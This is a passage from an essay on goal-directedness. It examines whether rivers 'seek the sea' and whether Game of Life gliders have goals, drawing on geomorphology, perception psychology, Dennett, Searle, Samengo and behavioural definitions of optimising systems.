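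Mackin's definition uses goal language when it describes the slope as "delicately adjusted to provide" the velocity required, but Mackin was careful to distinguish cause from effect. Over many years, the amount of sediment that reaches a graded river depends on the rock, plants and hillsides of its basin, and the water's velocity changes to match. Mackin therefore calls the load a cause and the velocity an effect, whereas an engineer would normally say that the velocity determines how much sediment the water carries. Mackin used so few equations mainly because one that relates load and velocity can be read in either direction.

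Mackin's account gives the sea the same role as the stream power law does, but through a different mechanism. Load and discharge, which come from upstream, determine the slope, and base level determines the height at which the river has that slope. Mackin also describes what amounts to a test of persistence, in which movements of the crust tilt part of a graded river. The river cuts down or fills in until the old slope returns, provided the movements have not also changed the load, the discharge or the base level.

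A large enough disturbance can prevent this adjustment. The Shoshone River once ran through a gap in the Pryor Mountains in Montana, until a diversion took away its headwaters. The reduced river could not move the debris its tributaries brought in, so the debris piled up, possibly 700 feet thick, and the water in the gap eventually reversed direction.

Kesseli argued in 1941 that rivers cannot reach equilibrium because their discharge and velocity never stay constant, and that geologists should give up the idea of grade. Mackin replied that the equilibrium holds over a period of years, even though floods repeatedly scour the bed and fill it again. Purposive language has also caused confusion. A 2005 column in the *Star-Bulletin*, a Hawaiian newspaper, describes every stream as "always striving for equilibrium". A University of Kentucky commentary on the term defines equilibrium more plainly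 as the condition a river reaches once it has finished responding to a change.

### Chance and least work

The laws of water flow and sediment movement do not fully determine a river's shape. With a given slope and discharge, a river could be wide and shallow or narrow and deep. Leopold and Langbein call rivers "hydraulically indeterminate", meaning that there are fewer equations than unknowns. Many researchers have filled the gap with an extremal hypothesis, the assumption that a river takes whatever form minimizes or maximizes some quantity, often energy loss. Yang (1971), in *Potential Energy and Stream Morphology*, proposed that a stream "chooses its course of flow" to expend potential energy at the lowest possible rate.

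Leopold and Langbein proposed that energy in a river system tends toward its most probable distribution, given the physical constraints. In their view, least work is a special case of this tendency that other constraints keep rivers from fully reaching.

A pack of five white cards and one black card can illustrate how a river descends to the sea. The number of white cards stands for height above sea level. Each step replaces a randomly drawn card with a black one, so drawing a white card lowers the height by one and drawing a black card leaves it unchanged. The average height after *x* steps is 5 × (5/6)^*x*, which falls to 0.81 after ten steps. The curve is steep at first and flattens toward sea level, as the profiles of many large rivers do.

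This model differs from everything earlier in the section because the chance of a downward step depends on the number of white cards left. The height above the sea therefore affects every step, although no force on water in the hills depends on that height. Leopold and Langbein defend the choice by arguing that higher land allows a wider range of slopes. This argument concerns the set of possible profiles, so it may help predict an average profile, but it doesn't explain how any particular river gets its profile.

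Their model of a stream network does not have this problem. They started a row of random paths an inch apart on graph paper, let each one move left, right or ahead, and merged any two that met. Hydrologists call the smallest unbranched streams first-order. Second-order streams have only first-order tributaries, and so on. In the random network, average stream length grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each order to the next, within the range of 2.5 to 3.7 that Robert Horton had found in real rivers. A network can therefore have realistic proportions even if the process that made it minimises nothing.

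### Optimal channel networks

The best-developed extremal hypothesis concerns the whole branching network. *Energy Dissipation, Runoff Production, and the Three-Dimensional Structure of River Basins* (Rodríguez-Iturbe, Rinaldo and colleagues, 1992) derives the main features of drainage networks from three principles of energy expenditure, including that the network as a whole expends as little energy as possible. Researchers call networks that meet this condition optimal channel networks.

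The energy that water loses at a site is proportional to the amount of water times the drop in height, or roughly *A* × *S*, where *A* is the area drained and *S* is the slope. If the slope is inversely proportional to the square root of the area, the energy loss is proportional to the square root of *A*. Adding these square roots over all sites gives the total for the network, up to a constant factor.

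To see why branching lowers the total, suppose two neighbouring sites must together carry the runoff from eight sites, including themselves. If they share it equally, the sum is √4 + √4 = 4. If one carries seven sites' worth and the other only its own, the sum is √7 + √1 ≈ 3.65. Gathering water into fewer channels saves energy, but it can also add to the total by sending water on detours through more sites. A tree of merging channels is a compromise between gathering the water and avoiding detours.

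To find such a network, a computer typically starts with a random one and tries a random change to one of its links. It calculates the new total, keeps the change if the total has fallen and undoes it otherwise. It stops when many changes in a row, 1,000 in one version, have failed to lower the total. The program has to store the old total and compare the new one with it. Nothing in a river does this, so if rivers end up with low totals, something else must account for it.

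*Evolution and selection of river networks* (Rinaldo, Rigon and colleagues, 2014) reports the mathematical result that networks that minimise total energy dissipation are stationary solutions of the general equation for landscape evolution. A landscape with such a network has stopped changing, because erosion and uplift balance everywhere. A simulation in *Cellular Models for River Networks* shows the same connection, though its rules make no assumption about total energy. In one run, the total fell almost steadily from 7,600 to between 6,700 and 6,800, then levelled off.

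Real rivers do not reach the lowest possible total. *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks* found that the statistics of the best network overall differ from those of real rivers. Networks that no small change can improve, known as local minima, match real rivers much better. This suggests that a river soon gets stuck in one of many local minima, which act as attractors and are mostly not the optimum. Which one it reaches probably depends on the initial surface, because *Dependence of river network scaling on initial conditions* (2009) found that the initial surface affects the final, steady-state structure of simulated networks.

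### Whether minimising energy explains anything

The hypothesis has had critics for decades. Griffiths (1984) published a critique titled *Extremal hypotheses for river regime: An illusion of progress*, and defended it in *Water Resources Research* against a published comment. Part of the difficulty is that there are many such hypotheses and they are hard to tell apart. Goodwin, Caamaño and Tranmer (2019), in *Evaluation of extremal hypotheses in an undeveloped alluvial river*, tested several of them along 16 kilometres of a river system in Chilean Patagonia. Many correctly indicated the trend toward and away from equilibrium, but it was not possible to choose between them from the data.

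Still, the hypotheses make useful predictions. In *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks*, Strong and Mudd (2022) assumed that networks minimise energy expenditure along their paths and compared the results with river junctions around the world. The theory accounted for much of the variation in junction shape, including the effect of climate, but not for the tendency of small tributaries to join large rivers on the outside of big bends.

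Good predictions don't show that the minimum is a cause, and the clearest reason to doubt that it is comes from Hooshyar, Anand and Porporato (2019), *Variational Analysis of Landscape Elevation and Drainage Networks*. They took the stream power law with *n* = 1, ignored the slow creep of soil, and studied landscapes where erosion balances uplift. They proved that when *m* is between 0 and 1, such a landscape has a lower average height than small variations on it. Average height here corresponds to the energy the water loses on its way down. When *m* is above 1, the landscape has a higher average height than small variations on it, and when *m* is exactly 1, the average is the same for every balanced landscape.

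The two neighbouring sites show where the reversal comes from. With *n* = 1 the balanced slope is proportional to *A*^(−*m*), so the energy lost at a site is proportional to *A*^(1−*m*):

| Value of *m* | Runoff shared equally (4 and 4) | Runoff concentrated (7 and 1) | Effect of concentrating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.65 | Lowers the total |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.38 | Raises the total |

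In all three cases, water runs down the steepest slope and wears away the ground, and Hooshyar and colleagues' simulations produce branching channels. The channels branch even when branching raises the total, so minimising energy does not seem to be what makes them branch. Real rivers are probably on the minimising side, because an *m* above 1 with *n* = 1 would make slope fall with area much faster than field studies find. But that depends on the exponent in the erosion law, and would be true whether or not anything favoured low totals.

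The extremum for a channel's cross-section may not be a minimum. Faraoni and Veilleux (2026), in *Laboratory rivers extremize friction and are cosmological analogues*, studied small, smoothly flowing laboratory rivers whose sediment is just on the point of moving. The depth of such a river follows a sine curve from bank to bank. They showed that this curve is an extremum of the friction on the bed, and concluded that it maximises both friction and energy loss. Their argument for a maximum is weaker, because they tested only two small changes to the curve, each a single hump across the channel. Both gave a lower value, but their formula gives a higher one for a change with two humps, so the curve is neither a maximum nor a minimum. They caution that real rivers are turbulent and usually carry sediment.

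Defenders of extremal principles point to the success of similar principles in physics. In *A philosophy of rivers*, Nanson and Huang (2018) base their account of how rivers adjust themselves on the principle of least action, which covers a wide range of physical laws. They argue that channels formed in a river's own sediment evolve toward minimum energy unless something external, such as vegetation, interferes. They don't attribute purposes to rivers, and in their subtitle they call the change "teleomatic", Ernst Mayr's word for processes that reach an endpoint through natural law alone.

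The comparison with physics supports a more modest conclusion than they draw. A least-action principle usually restates the same local laws and adds no further cause. Hooshyar and colleagues prove something similar for landscapes, where a condition on average height can replace the equation for the flow of water. "The river minimises energy loss" is then explanatory shorthand for what downhill flow and erosion produce together. The principle is more than shorthand when researchers use it to supply a missing equation, such as one for a channel's width, but it then stands in for a process they have yet to describe, perhaps how banks collapse or how roots hold them together.

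Researchers have described some of these processes without using totals for the whole basin. Yossi Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Path selection in the growth of rivers*, found that a rule for how each channel grows in its immediate surroundings can characterise the structure of a whole network. A geomorphologist at the University of Kentucky describes hydraulic selection, in which steeper, larger and smoother channels concentrate the force of the water. The concentrated flow scours these channels further, so they tend to outlast shallower, rougher ones. This process depends on how much water each channel carries and how hard it scours the bed, not on the energy loss of the whole basin.

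## Why observers describe such systems by goals

People say that gliders head for corners and rivers seek the sea, even when they know that no destination appears in the rules of the Game of Life or in the formulas for flowing water and erosion. Human perception partly explains this habit, and the usefulness of such descriptions may explain much of the rest.

### Goals in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, who fought, hid and chased each other. *Implicit judgement of geometric agents* (Kenward, 2019) recalls that viewers saw one featureless triangle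 as "dominating" and "power-loving".

Varrier and Finn (2026) call the effect highly robust and report that most neurotypical people explain such movements by goals, beliefs and desires without prompting. In a replication 75 years after the original, 66 people watched new animations of 13 to 23 seconds and again gave them social meanings, though some did this much more than others. The habit may not be common to all primates. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021, *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*) tested monkeys with the Heider and Simmel films and did not find it.

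Very slight cues can make a moving object seem to have a goal. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* compares two clips of a red circle moving toward a green one. In one, the red circle hits the green circle and sets it moving. In the other, the green circle moves off just before contact and seems to be running away. The clips look almost the same, except that the second has no visible push, which is also true of a glider crossing an empty grid.

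Infants also seem to go by whether a movement is an efficient way to reach an end. In experiments that György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues published in 1995, one-year-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it took a new, straight path. Infants who had first watched the same jump with the barrier standing where it blocked nothing showed no such difference. A follow-up in 1999 found the effect at nine months but not at six.

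In Gergely and Csibra's view, an infant only has to relate the circle's movement to its end state and the obstacles in between, and need not attribute thoughts to the circle. Adults similarly expect movements to be efficient. In *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, McDonough and Bach (2023) report an online replication of an experiment in which people judged the path of a reaching hand. In the original, people reported a straight reach as higher than it was if an obstacle stood in the way, and an unnecessarily high reach as flatter than it was. The replication again found a bias toward efficient paths.

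A river on a map seems to fit this expectation because many of its bends go around higher ground. The map doesn't show most of the hollows that once trapped the river's water, because they have since filled in.

An impression that a moving thing has a goal is not good evidence that it has one. Heider and Simmel's triangles had no goals, although viewers saw goals in their movements. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes in ways that resemble chasing and hiding, so the viewers had found a real regularity and were wrong only about its source.

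### False purposes under time pressure

Knowing the science does not entirely remove the habit of explaining nature by purpose. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some falsely explained things by purpose, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Scientists with no time limit accepted 15 per cent of these. Those who had only 3.2 seconds per sentence accepted 29 per cent, although they still did well on control sentences unrelated to purpose.

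Students and other members of the public accepted more of the false explanations than the scientists did. However, humanities academics did no worse than the scientists, according to The Psychologist, so extended education in general, rather than training in physics or chemistry, seems to reduce the tendency. Rottman (2017) cites a growing body of research supporting the view that the bias is a resilient feature of the human mind.

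In an interview, *Do leaves exist to provide shade* (2012), Kelemen traces the work with scientists back to earlier research on children. From about preschool age, children find it sensible that rivers exist so that crocodiles have somewhere to live. Kelemen suspects that adults still explain things by purpose by default, and that scientists learn to override this, which takes time. Alternatively, people in a hurry may accept a sentence because its parts are true. Trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it; only the "so that" is false. The control sentences show that the scientists were not answering carelessly, but they do not obviously rule out this second explanation.

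The study also concerns a different kind of statement from "the river seeks the sea". A child who thinks rivers are for crocodiles has a view about why rivers exist, but need not have one about where the water is going. The experiments on moving shapes are closer to the case of gliders and rivers.

### Three ways to predict a system

People often describe such systems by goals, and the habit might persist because it works. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) treats attributing goals as a strategy for prediction and compares it with two others.

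Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a system is made of and applies the laws of physics to it. In principle this always works, but it is often far too laborious. The design stance is quicker. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as its makers intended, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or too cold to run.

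The intentional stance goes further and treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best satisfies those wants according to those beliefs. People routinely predict one another this way. Dennett also applies the stance to chess computers, clams and lightning. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, so a pump can be protected by giving the lightning a more obvious path.

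Dennett raises the objection that if the stance works on lightning, it may seem to work on everything. His example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

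A harder objection is that the stance may only reflect our limitations. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. Dennett replies that even these Martians could miss something objective. They could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to order 500 shares and still not notice that countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to use the stance, but how well it works does not depend on their choice.

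### What a description saves

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gave a more exact account of what an observer finds. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, one can send the much shorter message "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. In a picture with no pattern, the exceptions take up as much room as the description saves.

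People often ignore the exceptions and accept some errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Jones can get just as rich as Brown because his pattern takes less work and lets him place more bets, even though Brown might call it an illusion. Which pattern is better depends on how serious the errors are and how much calculation the observer can do.

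Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, where we can compare descriptions of the same events at different levels. Nothing moves at the level of cells; motion appears only when we talk about gliders, which makes prediction much easier. Suppose a glider starts near the top left corner of an otherwise empty 100-by-100 grid, and we want to know where it will be after 200 steps. Applying the rules to every cell takes 10,000 × 200 = 2 million updates. Updating only the 25 cells in and around the glider at each step would still take 5,000. Anyone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps can divide 200 by 4 and add 50 to each coordinate.

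Describing a glider by a goal mostly saves the work of calculating where it will go. The rules and the starting grid already describe all 200 steps very compactly, but working out the result from them is slow. The goal description gives a quick answer, which may be wrong if stray cells get in the glider's way.

On an empty grid, saying that a glider "wants to go south-east" leads to the same prediction as saying that it "moves one cell diagonally every four steps", except that it leaves out the speed. Near debris, the goal description predicts less well, because something that wanted to go south-east would avoid obstacles and return to its course after a deflection, and a glider does neither. If we say that a glider that has turned round now wants to go north-west, we are choosing the desire to fit what has already happened, as with the lectern.

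The river is a closer case, because "it seeks the sea" saves work. To predict where a stream will end from "water runs downhill", we need the heights of the land along its whole course. We can predict it from "it seeks the sea" without knowing any heights, and a lost hiker who follows the stream on that basis will usually reach the coast. The prediction is wrong in a closed basin such as the Volga's, but Jones would treat such cases as noise and go on betting, which would be acceptable by Dennett's standard.

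A hiker who follows a stream because "water seeks the sea" could rely equally well on "streams usually end at the sea", which succeeds and fails in the same cases. Both save work by naming the endpoint. The word "seeks" would add something only if it supported a further prediction, for example that water would pass up a steep drop into a closed hollow and take a gentler slope that leads to the coast, but water does not do this.

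Dennett also describes a way to test such an attribution. A restaurant sign offering a free lunch in English will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing the colour of the lettering affects the crowd much less than changing whether passers-by can understand the sign, so the sign's meaning helps to cause the crowd. The equivalent test for a river is to lower the sea it flows into while leaving the slopes upstream as they are. This does not affect water in the hills until erosion has worked its way up to them.

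Describing a system by its goals can help an observer predict what it will do, even in the Game of Life. One could in principle build a computer there, partly from streams of gliders, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess, which might take ten trillion cells. An observer who knew what it was could predict its next move in their head by looking for a good one, instead of working out trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The computer follows the same rules as a single glider, so the simplicity of those rules doesn't explain why "it wants to go south-east" is an empty thing to say about a glider. Researchers have since turned comparisons of this kind into numerical scores.

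*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that a goal description must unify behaviours that nothing else unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. Gliders and rivers don't meet this condition because a simple mechanism already covers all the cases. The glider's four-step cycle covers every undisturbed glider, and "downhill" covers the water whether it ends in the sea or in a salt lake.

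### Thirsty lawns and intelligent water

The philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), objects to making the matter depend on prediction. Suppose I say that I am thirsty because I have had nothing to drink all day, and that my lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The first statement is true because I have a feeling that involves a desire to drink, while the second is a harmless figure of speech, used because I would be thirsty in the lawn's position.

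"I am thirsty" and "My lawn is thirsty" both seem to describe intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle calls the speaker's intentionality intrinsic and the lawn's merely "as-if", which he insists is not a kind of intentionality. Sentences and maps have derived intentionality. A French sentence about thirst really does mean something, but its meaning comes from the people who speak French.

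Searle uses water flowing downhill as an example of as-if intentionality. We can describe the water as trying to reach the bottom, "ingeniously seeking the line of the least resistance", and calculating the angle of the slope and the size of the rocks. Searle argues that if this is enough to make water mental, then everything is mental. Everything follows laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, which we can always redescribe as an attempt to do something, just as we could say that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the earth.

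Searle also argues more directly that behaviour is not enough to determine what someone wants. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, perhaps because they have never heard of H₂O. Yet everything they do to get water is also a way of getting H₂O, so their behaviour alone does not determine which of the two they want. In the same way, a glider's path does not determine what counts as its destination. For Searle, what a person wants is determined by how the thing wanted appears from that person's point of view. He holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious.

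The first argument does little to undermine Dennett's view, since he had already answered a version of it with the example of the lectern. He points this out with some irritation in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993). Saying that water calculates the slope gives us no predictions beyond those we get from saying that it runs downhill, and the same is true of the stone. Using successful prediction as the standard therefore does not make everything mental.

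Dennett's main complaint is that Searle allows nothing between literal and metaphorical talk of representation. Suppose neurophysiologists find that one state of a spider's nervous system varies with the position of a fly in the web, and another with the best route to it. It would be natural to say that these states represent the fly and the route. On Searle's view, that is literally true if the spider is conscious and only a metaphor if it is not. Searle admits he has no idea whether creatures such as fleas and snails are conscious, so the researchers could not tell which kind of statement they were making, however much they learned about how the spider catches flies.

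Dennett describes a gradual transition from as-if intentionality to the real thing, with no point at which one becomes the other. A thermostat has a state that we might call a belief that the room is too cold. But if we connect the device to a water tank, the same state will regulate the water level, so it was hardly about temperature in the first place. We could then give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes, and more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room.

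Two people might interpret a woman called Ella differently, both predict her behavior well for years, and still disagree about what she will do on some important occasion. Whoever turns out to be wrong can dismiss the error as noise, and next time the other may be wrong. Dennett thinks there need not be any further fact that settles which of them has described her real beliefs. Many people will find this harder to accept about Ella than about a machine, because she may feel that she knows quite well what she believes, and Searle's position is strongest in her case.

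Searle would say that neither gliders nor rivers have intrinsic intentionality, and Dennett's test gives no reason to treat either as an agent. They would disagree about the chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life. Dennett would count it as a believer if the strategy predicts it well enough, while Searle would want to know whether it could cause consciousness. A position between theirs is also possible. If part of the pattern specified checkmate and helped produce the moves that lead to it, the pattern would have a goal in the sense defined earlier. We could establish this by studying the mechanism, without first deciding whether anything in it is conscious.

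### Where the observer draws the border

The physicist Inés Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives observers a larger role than Dennett does. In Samengo's view, observers bring goals into existence by choosing what to count as the system, rather than only finding them in the world.

The argument starts from plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points. A football can start anywhere in the stadium and end up in the net, and we can then no longer tell from its position where it started. Samengo describes this as a fall in entropy, which here measures how many states the system might be in. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe never loses information about the past. The information missing from the ball must therefore have gone somewhere else, and the ball seems goal-directed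 only because we have left that other place out of our description.

Samengo's clearest example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through from right to left but never back, until they are all on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules and we track only which chamber each one is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting arrangements and one final arrangement, so the gas loses 100 bits of information about how it started. Someone who looked only at the gas could accurately say that it wants to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds those 100 bits. If we count the demon as part of the system, the entropy has not changed and there is no goal to describe.

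The same reasoning applies to a river. Suppose its drainage basin is divided into 1,024 equal squares and a raindrop is equally likely to fall on any of them. It takes 10 bits to specify where the drop fell. If all the water leaves by one mouth, the drop's position there gives no information about which square it came from. That information has passed into heat and tiny currents along the way. We leave these out when we say that the river seeks the sea, and a description that included them would show no convergence. By contrast, a lone glider on an empty grid loses no such information, because each starting position leads to a different later position, so Samengo's observer has no goal to describe.

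Samengo thinks that observers should attribute a goal to a system only when doing so predicts its behavior well enough to justify the effort, because brains model the world in order to predict it. If the demon worked only on some days, "the gas wants to shrink" would predict the gas's behavior wrongly on the others. People who see hidden intentions behind everything also predict badly. Dennett's view on this point is similar.

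The conclusion that goals are a mental construct of observers goes further than the argument supports. An observer can choose to follow the gas alone or the gas together with the demon, but whether many starting states then lead to one end state is a matter of fact. For example, drawing a border around half of the gas in a sealed box with no demon will not make that gas shrink.

The Game of Life also lacks the reversible laws on which the argument depends. In the earlier example, the stray cell placed in a glider's path died in one step and left the grid as if it had never been there. No record of the cell could survive elsewhere, because nothing exists outside the grid. Two different starting states therefore led to the same outcome, even when the description leaves out no detail. No one would say that the grid had the goal of removing the stray cell, so this kind of convergence does not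 seem to be enough for a goal either.

Samengo holds that looking for goals is itself goal-directed behaviour. If a goal exists only where an observer has constructed one, the observer's own goal needs another observer, and so on without end. Samengo suggests that a brain might construct its own self much as it constructs other agents, but admits having no finished account of how.

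## Tests and scores of goal-directedness based on behaviour

Dennett largely leaves it to observers to judge when a goal description is worth using. Others have tried to replace that judgement with a test of what a system does, or would do in other circumstances, without looking inside it. Early tests classify a system as goal-directed or not, while most recent ones give it a score.

### Romeo and the iron filings

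William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both head straight for their target when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely and never go round its edge, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another route. Romeo can vary his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet. James took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means to be the mark of a mind.

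The glider does even worse than the filings, which at least keep pressing toward the magnet. A glider that meets an obstacle usually breaks up, and one that survives may move in a new direction.

The river is harder to classify because dammed water does get past the wall. The water rises only because more keeps arriving from upstream, and gravity keeps its surface level, so it always reaches the lowest point of the rim first and spills over there. This looks as if the water had inspected the whole rim beforehand.

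Romeo will also walk away from Juliet for a while if that is the way round the wall. In a similar example from James, air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog swims back down and out under the rim. Water doesn't make such detours. In the strip of land described earlier, water in the pit would have to climb only 1 metre to continue to the sea, but it stays there if the rain stops. If Juliet moves to another house, Romeo sets off in a different direction, whereas lowering the sea makes no immediate difference to water in the hills.

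A demanding test of goal-directedness is whether a system will move away from its goal in order to reach it later. A fly that keeps hitting a windowpane fails this test, as iron filings do when a card blocks them from a magnet, but few people would conclude that the fly isn't trying to get out. Passing the test doesn't show what is inside a system either, since the *Portia* spider makes long detours by following a simple visual rule.

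### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a test of purpose that a machine could pass. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it is controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's errors as it acts. For example, when a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship drifts left, the sound comes from further to the right, and the rudder turns the torpedo back.

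Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the paper as a cornerstone of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, and traces its influence on Mayr and other biologists. Comparing organisms to self-correcting machines made it possible to discuss purpose without invoking mysterious forces or future causes.

A river has negative feedback in a loose sense, because its slope returns to balance whether it becomes too steep or too gentle. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) requires signals from the goal, and water in the hills receives none from the sea. The river also doesn't compare its slope with a stored value. The glider has no feedback in either sense, because nothing corrects its heading after a deflection.

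Requiring a signal from the goal causes trouble when the goal doesn't exist. A cat can wait for hours at an empty mouse hole, although no mouse is sending it signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem, which he called the difficulty of the missing goal object, in 1959. One could reply that the signals come from the hole, or from something in the cat's brain, but then the account depends on what is inside the cat and is no longer a test of behaviour.

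Other critics thought that feedback was not enough. Mayr held that a program, rather than feedback, makes a process goal-directed. Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that the cybernetic account blurred the difference between a system's own purpose and one its makers gave it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor without anticipating anything. The 1943 paper had partly allowed for this by treating prediction as a further grade of behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, but a simple homing device steers toward where its target is now.

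### Independent variables and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) tried to define adjustment to circumstances without mentioning signals. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun is following a plane. The plane's position a moment ago affects both where the plane is now and where the gun is pointing. If the plane had been somewhere else then, both would have been different, but they would still have matched, and the shell would still have hit. Sommerhoff called this relation directive correlation. It holds when an earlier circumstance could have varied within limits, changing both the surroundings and the system's response, and the two together would still have produced the same outcome.

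A graded river seems to meet this condition. How much gravel the mountains have shed over the past few thousand years affects both the load the river now receives and the slope it has built. If they had shed more, the load would be heavier and the slope steeper, and the river would still carry the load away.

Nagel, who drew heavily on Sommerhoff, required persistence and plasticity, and added that the variables that compensate for each other must be independent. At any given moment, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the other, at least within the range where the system works. For example, the kidneys can remove water from the blood while the muscles release water into it. Physically, any rate of removal could occur alongside any rate of release, so the water content stays steady because of how the body is organised. The variables need to be independent only at a single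 moment, because they must affect each other over time to compensate.

The marble in a bowl shows why Nagel wanted this condition. The marble has both persistence and plasticity, yet it is odd to say that it has a goal. The condition excludes it because the force that returns the marble depends on its distance from the bottom. In a given bowl, the force on a marble 6 centimetres from the bottom cannot be the force that would act on it at 2 centimetres. In a heated room, by contrast, the heater can be on or off when the temperature is 15 degrees, and a thermostat is needed to link the two.

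Like the marble, water running downhill fails the condition because its position on the land determines which way gravity pulls it. The river's slope seems to fail as well, because in the stream power law the slope at a given point determines the rate of erosion, and erosion changes the slope.

However, the result depends on which variables we compare. A river can also adjust by changing its width, as the Bagmati and the Peikang seem to do. At a given moment, a river of any width can have any slope, and both affect how fast it erodes or carries sediment. If we compare those two, a river that can adjust either one arguably passes. Even the marble passes if we compare its position with the tilt of the bowl. At a given moment it can be anywhere in the bowl at any tilt, but it always moves to the new lowest point. Nagel could object that whoever tilts the bowl is outside the system, but that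 would not exclude the river, because its width and slope are both part of it.

### Flint's optimising systems

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* drops the requirement of independence and considers only where a system ends up. An optimising system tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

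Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin excludes things like a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but water that has got out doesn't tend to go back in. The target set and the basin are the same, so nothing converges.

A river easily meets the definition. The target set consists of the configurations in which the water is in the sea, and the basin includes those in which the water is anywhere on the land that drains into it. A glider doesn't meet the definition, because it does not return to its old course after a deflection. The empty grid meets it, because one or two live cells added anywhere die in the next step.

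Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimising system, because a barrier across the slope would stop it. If we add a robot to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The combined system is also easier to redirect, like the robot with the vase, whereas no tiny change will make the ball alone roll somewhere else.

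Readers of the essay objected, among other things, that the clause about perturbations is redundant because, as with the marble, a disturbance within the basin only changes the starting point. The definition then requires little more than an attractor, which many systems have. A metal bar that is hot at one end tends toward an even temperature from a huge range of starting states, but nobody thinks it is trying to.

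A more serious objection is that the size of the basin depends on how we describe the system. Suppose we add 20 on-off variables to the description of a river, all of which reset to "off" after one step. The basin now contains about a million (2²⁰) times as many states, while the target set stays the same size. The river looks like a far more powerful optimiser, although its water has not changed. Another reader pointed out that if we describe a closed physical system in full detail, the set of its possible states never shrinks. This is close to Samengo's argument about the football, and it means that Flint's definition applies to physical systems only if we leave out some details.

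The definition also excludes some things that seem to have goals. One reader imagined a machine that protects a chess position for as long as it can but does nothing to restore it once someone has disturbed it. Its target set is no smaller than its basin, so the definition excludes it for the same reason as the bottle cap. Another reader suggested a traveller who always wants to go faster and so has no final state to aim for.

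I don't think the breadth of the definition is a fatal fault, because Flint was not trying to define goals. The essay classes a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. Heylighen's account does equate goals with attractors, and restricts them to systems far from equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that this restriction rules out Lenia, a grid world related to the Game of Life, because Lenia has no obvious counterpart of energy. The paper leaves open whether the shape of a basin could provide a general measure of goal-directedness without the restriction.

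### Scoring predictions against chance

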